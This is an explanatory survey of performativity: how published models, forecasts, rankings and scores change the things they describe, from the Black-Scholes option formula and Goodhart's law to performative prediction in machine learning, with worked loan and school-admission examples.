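
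### Was it simply a good formula?

MacKenzie and Millo (2003), in *Constructing a market, performing theory*, attribute the formula's close fit before 1987 to changes in the market and to the formula's use in arbitrage. They reject the simpler explanation that the formula was the right way to price options and traders gradually learned this, and they deny that it described a price pattern that already existed.

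MacKenzie's main evidence is that traders stopped following the formula after 1987, which would be odd if they had been learning the correct method. This is a good argument against the view that the formula was correct for all time. It is weaker against the more modest view that the formula was a good approximation while nobody worried about crashes, and that traders learned to worry about them in 1987.

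MacKenzie accepts that the formula's quality mattered. If an algebra mistake had doubled all its prices, market prices could not have matched it for long. In the simplified case above, the option would have sold for \$10, and anyone could have sold it, spent \$5 on the half share and the loan, and kept the other \$5. Healy (2006), in *MacKenzie's Engine*, points out that the interesting claim of performativity must therefore lie somewhere between the trivial claim that people's practices make up a market and the false claim that any formula with enough authority behind it would have worked.

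Mixon (2009), in *Option Markets Implied Volatility*, compared option prices from before the formula with modern ones. The broad patterns, including the volatility skew, were the same in both periods, but modern price levels were much closer to the model's. Much of this change was visible as soon as the Chicago exchange opened, which suggests that centralised trading may explain some of what MacKenzie attributes to the price sheets. The skew, however, points towards the formula's influence, because the years in which it was weak or absent were the exception, and they were also the years in which traders relied most directly on the formula.

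Brisset (2017), in *On Performativity*, argues that the model never became self-fulfilling, and treats the crash as proof that the financial world never fitted the theory behind it. Brisset and MacKenzie disagree partly about what has to match the model. Option prices can agree with the formula's output even if share prices don't behave as it assumes. MacKenzie agrees that this assumption about share prices never became more accurate, and claims only that option prices moved closer to the formula's output and some market conditions moved closer to its other assumptions.

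On this evidence, effective performativity seems well supported, because the model changed how people traded and what regulators allowed. Barnesian performativity is plausible for a narrower prediction, that options on the same share should have the same implied volatility. Nobody can observe how Chicago's options market would have developed without the price sheets, and MacKenzie presents the conclusion as a conjecture.

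### Causing a change and constituting one

Even if MacKenzie has the history right, "performativity" may be the wrong word for it. Mäki (2013), in *Performativity*, objects that Austin's performatives constitute an action, whereas economic theories only cause effects. Saying "I promise" is itself the act of promising. A market comes to follow an option formula only if people learn the formula, trust it, calculate with it and trade.

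Mäki compares this with physics. Engineers use physics to build bridges, and the bridges would not stand without it, but nobody says that physics "performs" bridges. Markets do contain performatives in Austin's sense, such as a trader saying "done" to close a deal, but the trader performs that act, not economics. Mäki also points out that a promise to pay 100 euros is a complete promise to pay exactly that sum, whereas Barnesian performativity only requires the world to become more like the model. He argues that using one word for all these relations makes it harder to notice the difference between causing and constituting.

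Ortmann replies that Mäki has saved only part of Austin. The acts that Mäki calls genuine performativity are illocutionary, but Austin ended up counting perlocutionary acts, with their ordinary causal effects, among the ways of doing things with words. A theory that changes a market fits there without difficulty. But the same reply makes "performative" apply to nearly everything a scientist says, so Ortmann proposes three narrower terms:

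- Generic performativity: communicating a claim, model or theory has some effect on the world. When astronomers decided that Pluto was not a planet, textbooks changed and Pluto did not.
- Reflexive performativity: the communication changes the thing it refers to, in a way that affects how accurate it is. An economist who says that a bank is unstable may make it so.
- Constitutive performativity: the utterance creates the very thing it refers to, as "I resign" does.

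Ortmann uses "generic" more broadly than MacKenzie does, since Ortmann's sense doesn't require anyone in the economy to use the theory. "Reflexive" covers both Barnesian performativity and counterperformativity, so it doesn't specify whether the theory becomes more or less accurate. The third category keeps Mäki's distinction, and Ortmann expects that category to be of little interest to philosophers of science.

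Applying the new terms requires deciding what a model refers to, which is difficult for the option formula. One can read it as a description of market prices, in which case its use may have made it more accurate. One can also read it as a conditional statement that a certain price is rational given certain assumptions. That statement was equally true before and after traders adopted the formula, so on this reading the formula was only generically performative. Ortmann notes that Black and Scholes seem to switch between the two readings in their original paper. The same choice arises with the video site, where a recommendation can change what a viewer clicks on without changing what the viewer likes.

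### How widely the word has spread

Outside economics, "performativity" often has nothing to do with the accuracy of predictions. In *The modes of performativity* (2025), Unal, Polillo and colleagues, including MacKenzie, analysed 6,741 works that used the term. Their map of which works scholars cite together has Austin at the centre and separate clusters around him, including ones on markets, gender and education. Some education researchers use the word for a system of control through judgements, comparisons, rewards and sanctions, so a teacher who complains of "performativity" may mean that there are too many targets.

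Unal and colleagues look for what these uses share. They define performativity as an intervention in which someone represents a thing and thereby alters that thing or something connected to it. They then distinguish four modes by what changes:

- In the device mode, it is a tool. Cotton merchants, for instance, put out non-binding "rehearsal" prices to test the market before they agree on a real one.
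- In the actor mode, it is a person or group. The best-known example is Judith Butler's argument that people acquire a gender by repeatedly acting out social norms.
- In the representation mode, it is another representation. Statistics such as gross national product helped to establish the idea of "the economy" as a single object.
- In the network mode, it is a set of relations, such as those among Chicago's options traders, or among Facebook users who follow its suggestions of people they may know.

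The review also limits performativity to representations. People and devices act, but acting alone doesn't make them performative. This rule is useful for the cases here because it separates the effect of a forecast from the effect of whatever else its publisher does.

The four modes are less useful for deciding whether a prediction was self-fulfilling or self-defeating. They sort cases by what changed, and a change to a network can make a model either more or less accurate, so MacKenzie's older distinction between Barnesian performativity and counterperformativity is still needed. Unal and colleagues anticipate the objection that such a broad framework could dilute the concept further, and reply that connecting fields will achieve more than drawing boundaries.

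### Correcting the influence or using it

Modellers who know that a forecast will change behaviour can try to correct for its influence, as Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster does by publishing a number that will still be right after people have reacted to it. Or they can use the influence to bring about a better outcome.

Philosophers have argued about this mainly in connection with pandemics. As Ortmann recounts, Philippe van Basshuysen, Lucie White, Donal Khosrowi and Mathias Frisch argued in 2021 that judging epidemiological models by their predictive ability alone is unhelpful. A model that leads people to avoid infection may be valuable even if its forecast then turns out wrong. Eric Winsberg and Stephanie Harvard objected in 2022 that aiming to influence behaviour through modelling would never be justified and would seriously threaten democratic decision-making. In 2023 van Basshuysen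 nevertheless took up the idea that changing behaviour could be a legitimate purpose of a model, separate from the pursuit of knowledge.

Suppose that an epidemic will kill 100,000 people if nobody changes their behaviour, and that for every ten deaths forecast, frightened people prevent six. If a modeller corrects for this reaction and publishes a forecast of 62,500 deaths, 62,500 people die. If the modeller instead publishes 100,000, only 40,000 die, so the less accurate forecast saves 22,500 lives. By the same reasoning, it would be better still to publish 150,000, since only 10,000 would then die, even though the modeller knows that fewer people would die even if nobody reacted. A government that learned of this would have no honest estimate of a lockdown's benefits to weigh against its harms, and the public might not believe the next forecast.

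Much of the conflict disappears if the modeller publishes a conditional prediction, such as that 100,000 people will die if nobody changes their behaviour. This may alarm people as much as an unconditional prediction, and it remains true after they react. Van Basshuysen and colleagues compare epidemiologists with doctors, who can say what more exercise would do for a patient without knowing whether the patient will take it. Ortmann thinks the comparison is misleading because the doctor's advice does not alter the link between exercise and health. If changing behaviour were a purpose separate from truth, it would also seem to allow doctors to exaggerate the dangers of not exercising, which few people would accept.

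Some conditionals are less stable than the doctor's. How many lives a stay-at-home order would save depends on how many people obey it. That depends partly on how dangerous they think the disease is, which they may have learned from published forecasts. A forecast can therefore change both whether the government issues the order and whether it is true that "if the government issues this order, deaths will fall by half." Ortmann finds this plausible for pandemic models but says that van Basshuysen and colleagues offer little evidence that it happened. To show that it did, researchers would have to establish how effective the same order would have been if people had seen a different forecast.

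## When people react to being measured: looping effects, Goodhart's law and gaming

People may hear about a diagnosis, school ranking or credit score that describes them and respond to it. Several fields have terms for the result. These terms differ in whether the people, a statistic about them, or the classification itself has to change for the term to apply.

### Looping effects

The philosopher Ian Hacking coined the term "looping effect" for a process in which a classification changes the people it is applied to, and experts then have to change the classification because those people are no longer quite the same kind of people. In *Kinds of People* (2007), Hacking explains that this makes them "moving targets" for science.

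Hacking's simplest example is multiple personality. Around 1970, a few psychiatrists began to diagnose it in unhappy patients, who at first had the expected symptoms and two or three personalities each. Therapists began drawing out more personalities, and within a decade the average was seventeen. Psychiatrists then added the new symptoms to the standard description of the disorder. They also settled on a cause, repressed memories of childhood sexual abuse, and patients who knew the theory retrieved such memories. Patients stopped having fully separate personalities after the profession renamed the condition and no longer expected them.

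Clinics, training weekends and television talk shows also helped to spread the idea, and Hacking doesn't claim that the label caused all this alone. The argument also doesn't depend on whether multiple personality was "real". Someone who thinks undiagnosed cases existed in 1955 and someone who thinks there were no true cases even in 1985 could still agree that between those years it became a way for people to understand themselves and live among others.

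Tsou (2025), in *Hacking on Looping Effects and Kinds of People*, accepts the example but thinks such cases are rarer than Hacking suggests. A diagnosis of depression nearly always affects the person who receives it, but a looping effect occurs only if many patients change in the same way, and by enough that psychiatrists must revise what "depression" means. Some conditions also have a stable biological basis. Infants with the inherited disorder PKU need a diet low in one amino acid, whatever anyone believes about the diagnosis.

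A revised classification isn't enough to show looping. Hacking reports that an early London survey found autism in 4.5 of every 10,000 children, and that later estimates were about ten times higher. Two of the reasons he gives are that schools and doctors had learned to notice the symptoms and that the criteria had widened. Both would raise the figure even if no child had changed.

### Reactivity and law-school rankings

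"Reactivity" is the broader term. It covers any change in behaviour that people make because someone is observing, measuring or evaluating them, whether or not the measure changes afterwards. Social scientists long treated it as a nuisance that spoils measurements. *Rankings and Reactivity* (2007), by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder, studies reactivity itself, using *U.S. News & World Report*'s rankings of American law schools. It relies mainly on interviews with deans, other administrators and faculty at schools throughout the rankings.

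Espeland and Sauder identified two mechanisms, self-fulfilling prophecy and commensuration. Rankings could be self-fulfilling because part of a law school's rank came from a survey of its reputation, and lawyers and academics who knew little about the school could base their answers on its previous rank. Applicants also took small differences in rank seriously, so a school that slipped could lose strong students and slip further. Commensuration means expressing different qualities as amounts on one scale. A school that trains local public defenders is hard to compare with one that trains legal scholars, but a ranking places one above the other.

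Schools responded by moving money towards whatever the formula counted, such as scholarships for applicants with high test scores. They also redefined jobs, so that careers staff, for example, spent more time tracking down graduates to record their employment. Some schools gamed the formula by moving students with low scores into part-time programmes, which the rankings left out of the average, or by giving their own unemployed graduates temporary jobs. The interviews are good evidence of how staff understood and justified these decisions, but they can't show how different the schools would have been without the rankings.

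### Goodhart, Campbell and Lucas

Goodhart's law is one of three ideas from the 1970s that are often treated as the same warning. It is about statistical regularities that fail when someone relies on them for control. The economist Charles Goodhart stated it at a conference in Sydney in 1975, when central banks were having trouble with targets for the money supply. In a recollection reposted as *goodharts law* (2018), he describes it as a humorous, throwaway line, but there was a serious observation behind it. Oil shocks and high inflation could have weakened many monetary relationships in those years, but the breakdowns seemed worst in the ones policymakers had chosen as targets.

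*What is Goodhart's Law?* (Steele, 1999) stresses that the law concerns genuine regularities, not coincidences in the data, but that these regularities hold only under the institutions of the time. If a central bank restricts one type of deposit, for instance, commercial banks can offer a close substitute that the official statistic leaves out. The statistic may still be an accurate count of what it covers, but it is no longer a good guide to spending.

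Campbell's law, named after the psychologist Donald Campbell, is that the more people use a social statistic to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the activity it was supposed to monitor. One of Campbell's examples was a school programme in Texarkana that paid contractors according to pupils' gains on a test. The contractors taught the answers to particular questions, so scores rose without a matching rise in what the pupils could do. Rehearsing answers also took up lesson time in which pupils might have learned something.

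The Lucas critique, which Robert Lucas published in 1976, concerns the parameters of economic models. People base their decisions partly on the policy they expect, so parameters estimated under one policy may not hold under another. Suppose that unemployment, in per cent, is

$$u = 5 - 0.5(\pi - \pi^e),$$

where $\pi$ is inflation and $\pi^e$ is the inflation people expect. While everyone expects 2%, an economist who fits a line to the data will find $u = 6 - 0.5\pi$ and conclude that 6% inflation would cut unemployment to 3%. If the government adopts that policy permanently, people come to expect 6%. The line becomes $u = 8 - 0.5\pi$ and unemployment returns to 5%. Nobody has cheated, and all the figures are accurate. The critique also suggests a remedy that Goodhart's remark does not, which is to model how expectations depend on policy.

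Most people now know Goodhart's law in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." This is close to Campbell's law, and some uses are broader still. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) includes a variant in which nobody reacts to the measure. If a school admits the applicants with the highest marks on an imperfect test, it will tend to pick people who were lucky that day, so their ability will on average be lower than their marks suggest. This selection error would occur even if the applicants didn't know the test's purpose.

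### Publishing a rule that people can game

Computer scientists have used game theory to model gaming. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) begins with the finding that children from homes with many books do better at school. A school could use this to choose pupils, but parents who learned of the rule could buy books that nobody reads.

In their model, the school first publishes a rule $f$, which gives $+1$ for acceptance and $-1$ for rejection. A family that starts with characteristics $x$ can change them to $y$ at a cost $c(x,y)$, and chooses $y$ to maximise

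$$f(y) - c(x,y).$$

Acceptance is worth 2 units more than rejection, so a family changes its characteristics only if doing so costs less than 2 units. The school wants its decisions to match the correct answer for each family's original characteristics, and it chooses its decision rule $f$ knowing how families will respond.

Suppose there are 1,000 families: five own no books, five own one book, and so on up to 199. The school wants to accept the 500 families that originally own at least 100. A place is worth \$200 to every family and a book costs \$5, so a family will buy up to 39 books to get in. If the school publishes a cutoff of 100, every family with 61 to 99 books buys enough to reach it, and the school wrongly accepts 195 families.

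A school that anticipates this publishes a cutoff of 139. A family with 100 books buys 39 more for \$195 and gets in. A family with 99 would need 40, which would cost as much as the place is worth, so it doesn't buy them. All 1,000 decisions are now correct. But the 195 families with 100 to 138 books, all of which the school wanted from the start, have to spend an average of \$100 on books they may not want. The school's objective doesn't include this cost. The decisions are also all correct only if every family can afford the books it needs. The school would have admitted a family with 100 books and only \$50 to spare under the naive rule, but rejects it under the improved one.

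Keeping the cutoff secret doesn't necessarily help. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) examines designers who hide their rule but still assume that people respond as if they knew it. If the school keeps its cutoff of 139 secret and parents guess 120, nobody buys enough books to reach 139, and the school wrongly rejects all 195 families that it expected to do so. With a secret cutoff of 100 and the same wrong guess, it would make only 95 mistakes, by accepting families that started with 81 to 99 books. In this case, allowing for gaming makes the decisions worse because the school has misjudged what parents know.

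The books example is easy to solve because the cost depends only on how far a family has to move along one scale. Hardt and colleagues give an efficient method that gets close to the best possible rule for a wider class of costs. They tested it on spam from a Brazilian social network, where it beat a standard classifier even when gaming was modest and the estimate of the spammers' costs was partly wrong. They also prove that for arbitrary costs, even getting close to the best rule is NP-hard, so no efficient general method exists unless P = NP. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that even finding a locally optimal rule, roughly one that no small change would improve, can be computationally hard.

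### Gaming or improvement

Hardt and colleagues judge every decision against a family's original characteristics, so parents who buy 39 books and read them to their child every night count as gaming the rule just as much as parents who leave the books in the attic. The model cannot represent a family that becomes a better candidate by trying to satisfy the rule.

*Introduction to Performative Prediction* (Mendler-Dünner and Zrnic, 2024) separates the two possibilities. In the usual account of gaming, people change their features, meaning the characteristics a predictive model uses, but the outcome it predicts stays the same. In the alternative, changing the features also changes the outcome. The original correlation between books and grades isn't enough to tell which applies, because that depends on whether having more books causes better grades. If books merely indicate that parents are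 well educated, buying them doesn't improve grades, and a higher cutoff makes sense. If reading them helps, the school might prefer a rule that encourages families to buy them. The same problem arises when borrowers change their finances to raise a credit score.

### Colombia's poverty score

Mendler-Dünner and Zrnic use Colombia's poverty score as an example of people adapting to a prediction. The main study of the score suggests that officials did much of the adapting. Between 1994 and 2003, municipalities interviewed households and gave each family a score from 0, the poorest, to 100. Urban families scoring 47 or less qualified for subsidised health insurance. Some time after July 1997, the government released the scoring formula to municipal officials.

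Camacho and Conover (2010), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, analysed records covering about 18 million people in urban areas. From 1998, the number of people at each score dropped sharply just above 47, and the drop grew in later years. A recession in 1999 would not explain a drop at exactly 47, though it might have made more families poor. Camacho and Conover also calculated scores from separate household surveys in 1993, 1997 and 2003, which gave people no comparable reason to cheat, and found no such drop. They found none either when they worked out how many combinations of answers could produce each score, which ruled out a quirk of the formula.

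They then recalculated the scores from the recorded answers. Most matched the official ones, so in most places nobody had simply typed a lower score over the true one. But about 415,000 people belonged to groups with improbably similar answers. Of these people, 97% had scores below 47, compared with half the people in the 1993 survey, and 91% were interviewed after 1997. One municipality recorded interviews with roughly 45,000 people from different neighbourhoods on a single day, and gave them all a score of 31. They all had the same recorded schooling, earnings and possessions, and the same supervisor and data-entry worker.

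Local officials could have coordinated this, which would have been hard for families to do. The jump at 47 was larger where the previous mayoral election had been close, but only in the six months before the next election, when extra votes were most valuable. Camacho and Conover don't rule out cheating by families, and mention stories of people hiding possessions or borrowing children for the interview. They roughly estimate that about three million people had their scores changed. Some of these people may have needed the insurance, in which case changing their scores may have corrected a fault in the formula.

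Campbell's law describes the Colombian case better than strategic classification does. The families that Hardt and colleagues describe pay to change their own characteristics, whereas Colombian officials seem to have changed the data about other people, whose poverty stayed the same. The government introduced a new formula in 2003 and kept it secret, but Camacho and Conover cite a 2008 study that found individuals manipulating the new system.

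### The same form without gaming

The drivers leaving the concert respond to a published prediction, much as the parents respond to the school's cutoff, but the drivers aren't gaming anything. Kehrenberg and colleagues therefore reject the idea that performative prediction, the general machine-learning framework that includes strategic classification, is just another name for Goodhart's law.

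## Performative prediction in machine learning

In a 2020 paper, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues dropped the usual assumption that a model's data come from a fixed distribution. Their framework, performative prediction, describes how the data depend on the model without specifying why people react. Morgenstern and his successors mostly considered a single published forecast about the whole economy. In performative prediction, a model makes a separate prediction for each person, and both the outcomes and the characteristics used to predict them can change in response.

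### Stable and optimal models

Let $\theta$ stand for a model's adjustable parameters. The distribution map $D$ assigns to each $\theta$ the distribution of features and outcomes, $D(\theta)$, that results from deploying that model. The loss $\ell(z;\theta)$ is the model's error on a single case $z$, and the performative risk is the average loss on the data that the model itself produces:

$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta)}\,[\ell(z;\theta)].$$

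The parameters appear twice in this formula because they determine both the predictions and the data that people use to judge them. A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is performatively stable if no other model fits its own data better:

$$\theta_{PS} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta_{PS})}\,[\ell(z;\theta)].$$

A lender can test for stability by retraining on its latest data and checking whether the model changes. It can't test for optimality this way, because its data don't show what borrowers would have done under a different model. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, because nothing in the data contradicts them even if a better model exists.

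### A loan example

Suppose a lender assigns every applicant the same predicted default risk, $t$, and charges more interest when $t$ is higher. The extra interest makes some borrowers default, so the true default rate is $0.10 + 0.5t$. These numbers are invented for illustration.

If the lender starts with $t=0$, 10% of borrowers default. The lender retrains the model, which now predicts 0.10, and the higher interest pushes the default rate up to 15%. The next predictions are 0.15 and 0.175, and later ones approach 0.20. At 0.20 the model is stable and perfectly calibrated, because exactly 20% of borrowers default.

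But it isn't optimal. If a default counts as 1 and a repayment as 0, the average squared error is

$$(0.10+0.5t)(1-t)^2 + (0.90-0.5t)\,t^2 = 0.10 + 0.30t.$$

The expected squared error is 0.16 at the stable model, $t=0.20$, but only 0.10 at $t=0$. Predicting that nobody will default is wrong, since 10% of borrowers still do, but it keeps interest low and prevents many other defaults. Squared error is the squared gap between the predicted and actual default rates plus the unpredictability of individual outcomes. These are 0.01 and 0.09 at $t=0$, and 0 and 0.16 at $t=0.20$. The optimal model, $t=0$, has lower error despite being slightly miscalibrated because it makes borrowers much easier to predict.

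### When retraining converges

The main theorem of Perdomo and colleagues gives conditions under which retraining leads to a single stable model, whatever the starting point. It requires three things:

- The loss is $\gamma$-strongly convex in the parameters. Its graph is bowl-shaped, with a curvature of at least $\gamma$ everywhere, so there is one best model for any given data.
- The loss is $\beta$-smooth in the data. Changing a data point by a small amount changes the slope of the loss by at most $\beta$ times that amount.
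- The distribution map is $\varepsilon$-sensitive. If two models are a distance $d$ apart, the distributions they produce are at most $\varepsilon d$ apart. The distance between distributions here is the "earth mover's distance", the least work needed to turn one into the other by moving probability around. Changing a default rate from 15% to 20% means moving 5% of the probability from 0 to 1, so the distance is 0.05.

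If $\varepsilon < \gamma/\beta$, retraining converges. To see why, take two models a distance $d$ apart and retrain each on the data it produces. The two sets of data differ by at most $\varepsilon d$, so the slopes of the two average losses differ by at most $\beta\varepsilon d$. In a bowl with curvature of at least $\gamma$, a change of that size can move the lowest point by at most $\varepsilon\beta d/\gamma$. The lowest points are the retrained models, so they are closer together than the original ones whenever $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$ is below 1. Repeating this brings every starting model towards the same stable one, and after $k$ rounds

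$$\|\theta_k - \theta_{PS}\| \leq \left(\frac{\varepsilon\beta}{\gamma}\right)^k \|\theta_0 - \theta_{PS}\|.$$

In the loan example $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are both 2 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.5, so each retraining halves the distance to 0.20.

Perdomo and colleagues show that if any one of the three assumptions fails, retraining can fail to converge. For instance, let the loss be $\beta y\theta$, with $\theta$ between $-1$ and 1, and let the outcome $y$ be $\varepsilon\theta$. The loss is linear in $\theta$, so the best model is always at one end of the range. If the current model is positive, retraining on its data gives $-1$, retraining on the data from that model gives 1, and so on forever, however small the model's influence $\varepsilon$ on the data.

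They also prove a limit on how far a stable model can be from an optimal one if the loss is strongly convex and doesn't change too sharply with the data. This limit can be loose. In the loan example it is 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the actual distance is 0.20.

A simulation combined a real credit dataset with an invented rule for how applicants change features such as their number of open credit lines. Repeated retraining settled on a stable model within a few rounds when applicants reacted weakly, but diverged when they reacted very strongly. This agrees with the mathematics, but it doesn't show how strongly real applicants react.

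Neural networks also rarely satisfy strong convexity in the parameters, because their loss usually isn't convex in them at all. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe a version of the theorem in which people respond to a model's predictions instead of its parameters. That version requires convexity only in the predictions, which is much easier to satisfy. It's also more realistic, because most borrowers never see the parameters of a credit model.

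### Learning and steering

A model can achieve a low performative risk by fitting the current data well or by changing the data into something easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call these learning and steering. If $\phi$ is the model now in use and $\mathrm{Risk}(\theta, D(\phi))$ is the average loss of a new model $\theta$ on the current data, then

$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta) = \mathrm{Risk}(\theta, D(\phi)) + \big[\mathrm{Risk}(\theta, D(\theta)) - \mathrm{Risk}(\theta, D(\phi))\big].$$

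Ordinary training reduces the first term. The bracketed term is the effect of steering, which is negative when deploying the new model changes the data in a way that makes them easier for that model to predict.

Suppose the lender is using the stable prediction of 0.20 and considers switching to 0. On current data, the new prediction has an error of 0.20, compared with 0.16 for the old one. But switching lowers interest and therefore defaults, which reduces the new prediction's error from 0.20 to 0.10, an improvement the lender will never find by retraining alone.

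Steering helps borrowers in this case, but it could just as well harm them. Suppose the reaction is stronger, and the default rate is $0.10 + 1.2t$, up to a maximum of 100%. Starting from 0, the retrained predictions are 0.10, 0.22, 0.36, 0.54, 0.74, 0.99 and finally 1. The model is then both stable and optimal, with zero error, because it predicts that every borrower will default and every borrower does. (Retraining converges here even though $\varepsilon$ is too large for the theorem, whose condition is sufficient but not necessary.) A real lender would notice that it was losing money, so its loss function ought to include profit as well as accuracy. Even then, borrowers would be protected only where their interests coincided with the lender's.

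Steering can also exaggerate differences between groups. In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, an outcome becomes more likely when the model predicts it. Suppose the outcome would happen to 60% of one group and 40% of another if predictions had no influence, and that each percentage point a prediction is above or below 50% raises or lowers the actual rate by 0.2 points. The stable model predicts 62.5% and 37.5%, which match the actual rates. The optimal model predicts about 66.7% and 33.3%, although the actual rates are then about 63.3% and 36.7%. Overstating the difference moves both rates further from 50%, the rate at which outcomes are hardest to predict.

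Finding an optimal model usually means trying several models on real people, but the data from one deployment can rule out some of the others. Suppose the lender is using 0.20 and knows that the default rate changes by at most half as much as the prediction does. On its current data, a prediction of 1 would have an error of 0.80. The resulting change in the data could reduce this error by at most 0.40, so the performative risk is at least 0.40, compared with the current 0.16. The same calculation rules out every prediction above 0.70. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe search methods that use this kind of reasoning to avoid testing bad models. Experiments are still needed, since in this case the calculation doesn't show whether predictions below 0.20 are better.

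### Strong influence and stable signals

The convergence theorem applies mainly when a model has a modest influence on its data, but a large platform's influence may not be modest. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, studies what happens when it is strong. He assumes that the expected outcome is

$$\alpha f^*(x) + \beta h(x),$$

where $h(x)$ is the deployed model's prediction for item $x$, and $\beta$ now measures the strength of its influence. The stable signal, $f^*(x)$, is something the model doesn't affect, such as the quality of a video when the outcome is watch time. The loan example has the same form, with a stable part of 0.10 and an influence of 0.5.

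Hardt adds a penalty, $\delta$ times the square of the prediction, to the usual squared error. Retraining then gives

$$f_{t+1} = \frac{\alpha f^* + \beta f_t}{1+\delta},$$

which converges whenever $|\beta| < 1+\delta$. Machine-learning engineers normally use such penalties to stop a model from fitting random noise. Here the penalty weakens the feedback, so a large enough one controls any amount of influence. For the lender whose borrowers all ended up defaulting, a penalty of 2.4 makes the predictions settle at about 0.045 instead of climbing to 1.

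That prediction is less accurate, because 15.5% of borrowers default when it is used. Retraining recovers the direction of the signal, meaning the relative sizes of the predictions for different items, but not their absolute level. The relative sizes are enough for a ranking. Hardt shows that if scores matter only for ranking, rescaling them to a fixed overall size after each retraining also works, even with arbitrarily strong positive feedback. In his example, clicks depend 90% on where the platform displays an item and 10% on its quality. Repeated retraining still ends up ranking by quality, though perhaps slowly. The guaranteed reduction in a measure of the remaining error is only a tenth per round, and at that rate it takes 22 rounds to reduce it by 90%.

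In the simplest version, two rounds of retraining are enough to calculate the stable model without waiting for convergence. The lender's first three predictions are 0, 0.10 and 0.15. The second step is half as large as the first, so the model's influence is 0.5 and the stable prediction is $0.10/(1-0.5) = 0.20$. If the economy changes between rounds, the ratio of the steps no longer reflects the model's influence alone.

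This picture of retraining is more encouraging than the earlier theorem's, but it depends on how evenly the influence is spread. Hardt also analyses cases in which influence differs between items, where the predictions need not follow the stable signal. Suppose video A has a quality of 0.10 and an influence of 1.2, perhaps because people readily click on whatever the site promotes in its genre, while video B has a quality of 0.12 and an influence of 0.2. With a penalty of 2.4, A's score settles at about 0.045 and B's at 0.038, so the worse video ranks higher. A penalty above 5.2 would correct the order, but the site would have to know that it needed a penalty that high.

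The proofs also require every kind of item to remain in the data, so they don't cover a lender that refuses all applicants of one type.

### Effects on outcomes only

In *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (2022), Kim and Perdomo study a narrower case in which a prediction affects only the outcome of the person it concerns. Perdomo's later work on calibrated forecasts makes the same assumption. The assumption fits the loan example and a school that gives extra help to students who seem unlikely to graduate. It doesn't fit strategic classification, where people change their features.

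The navigation app doesn't fit easily either, because a driver's travel time depends on the routes the app gives other drivers. Even the school fits only if it has enough staff to help one student without leaving less time for another. Otherwise, the prediction for one student affects the other's outcome.

The restriction makes the optimal model much easier to find. The school needs to estimate how likely a student with given features is to graduate under each possible prediction. Then, for each student separately, it can choose the prediction with the lowest expected loss. If the school later adopts a different loss function, it can often reuse the same estimates.

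Those estimates are hard to get from past data. If a lender has always predicted a default risk of 0.20 and sees a default rate of 20%, it can't tell from that whether its predictions had any effect. In *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022), Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang treat the past prediction as an extra input when they model the outcome. This can identify the prediction's effect if, for instance, the lender randomised some of its predictions. It generally can't if each prediction was a smooth, fixed function of the applicant's features, because similar applicants then never received clearly different predictions. Like the other methods for finding the effect, this method requires the lender to have stored its predictions.

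### Environments with memory

The basic distribution map has no memory. Deploying the same model twice always gives the same data, whatever model came in between. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe an extension by Gavin Brown, Shlomi Hod and Iden Kalemaj in which the next distribution depends on the previous one as well as on the model. In a simple version, a fraction $\lambda$ of the population stays as it was in each period and the rest responds to the new model:

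$$Q_t = \lambda Q_{t-1} + (1-\lambda)\,D(\theta_t).$$

Memory can make a good model seem worse than it is at first. Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.5 and the lender switches from a prediction of 0.20 to 0. The default rate falls from 20% to 15% in the first period, then to 12.5%, and gradually approaches 10%. The error after one period is 0.15, down from 0.16. A lender that ran a trial this short would see only a sixth of the eventual improvement.

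This extension handles slow reactions better than permanent ones. It relies on a long-run distribution to define an optimal model, and the standard results assume that this distribution doesn't depend on where the population started. That assumption may be reasonable for drivers who take a few hours to find new routes, but it is less reasonable for a borrower whose bankruptcy under an old model still prevents them from buying a house ten years later.

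### Several models and performative power

When several organisations make predictions about the same people, the data depend on all their models. Suppose the default rate is 0.10 plus half the average of all lenders' predictions, because that average determines the typical interest rate. If the lenders simply retrain their models, their predictions all reach 0.20, as a single lender's would. Suppose instead that each lender accounts for the effect of its own prediction but treats the other lenders' predictions as fixed. A single lender would choose 0, but five equal lenders would settle at 0.125 and ten at about 0.167. With more lenders, each has less influence on the default rate and so gains less from trying to change it. As Kehrenberg and colleagues report, Georgios Piliouras and Fang-Yi Yu found that the models of several competing organisations can also fail to converge and instead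 change chaotically.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner review a measure of how much one firm can steer people, which they call performative power. Let $U$ be the people who deal with the firm and $F$ the set of changes it could make to its algorithm. For each person $u$, let $z(u)$ be their current data and $z_f(u)$ what their data would be after change $f$. Then

$$P = \sup_{f \in F} \frac{1}{|U|} \sum_{u \in U} \mathbb{E}\,[\mathrm{dist}(z(u), z_f(u))],$$

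which is the largest average change that the firm could cause. For the single lender at 0.20, the most drastic option is a prediction of 1, which would raise the default rate from 20% to 60%. If higher interest never prevents a default, the lender's power over defaults is 0.40. A legal limit on interest that kept $t$ at or below 0.30 would reduce this to 0.10, the drop in defaults from switching to $t=0$.

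A firm with no performative power can only learn from the data, because nothing it does changes them. In one model that Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe, just two firms reduce each other's power to zero if they offer identical services and users can choose freely between them. The lenders above keep some power because each one's prediction affects the interest that all borrowers pay. Measured power also depends on which outcomes and actions an investigator includes, so a firm can have great power over clicks and little over anything its users care about. An investigator can establish a minimum value for a firm's power by testing a single change, as researchers have done with search results.

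### Other names for the same thing

Several terms overlap with performative prediction but are not exact synonyms:

- "Decision-dependent distributions" is the usual term in mathematical optimisation. The decision needn't be a prediction. A shop that sets a price also changes the distribution of demand, for example, without forecasting anything.
- "Endogenous shift", as in Fybish and Susnjak's hospital example, specifies the cause of a shift but not its direction or mechanism.
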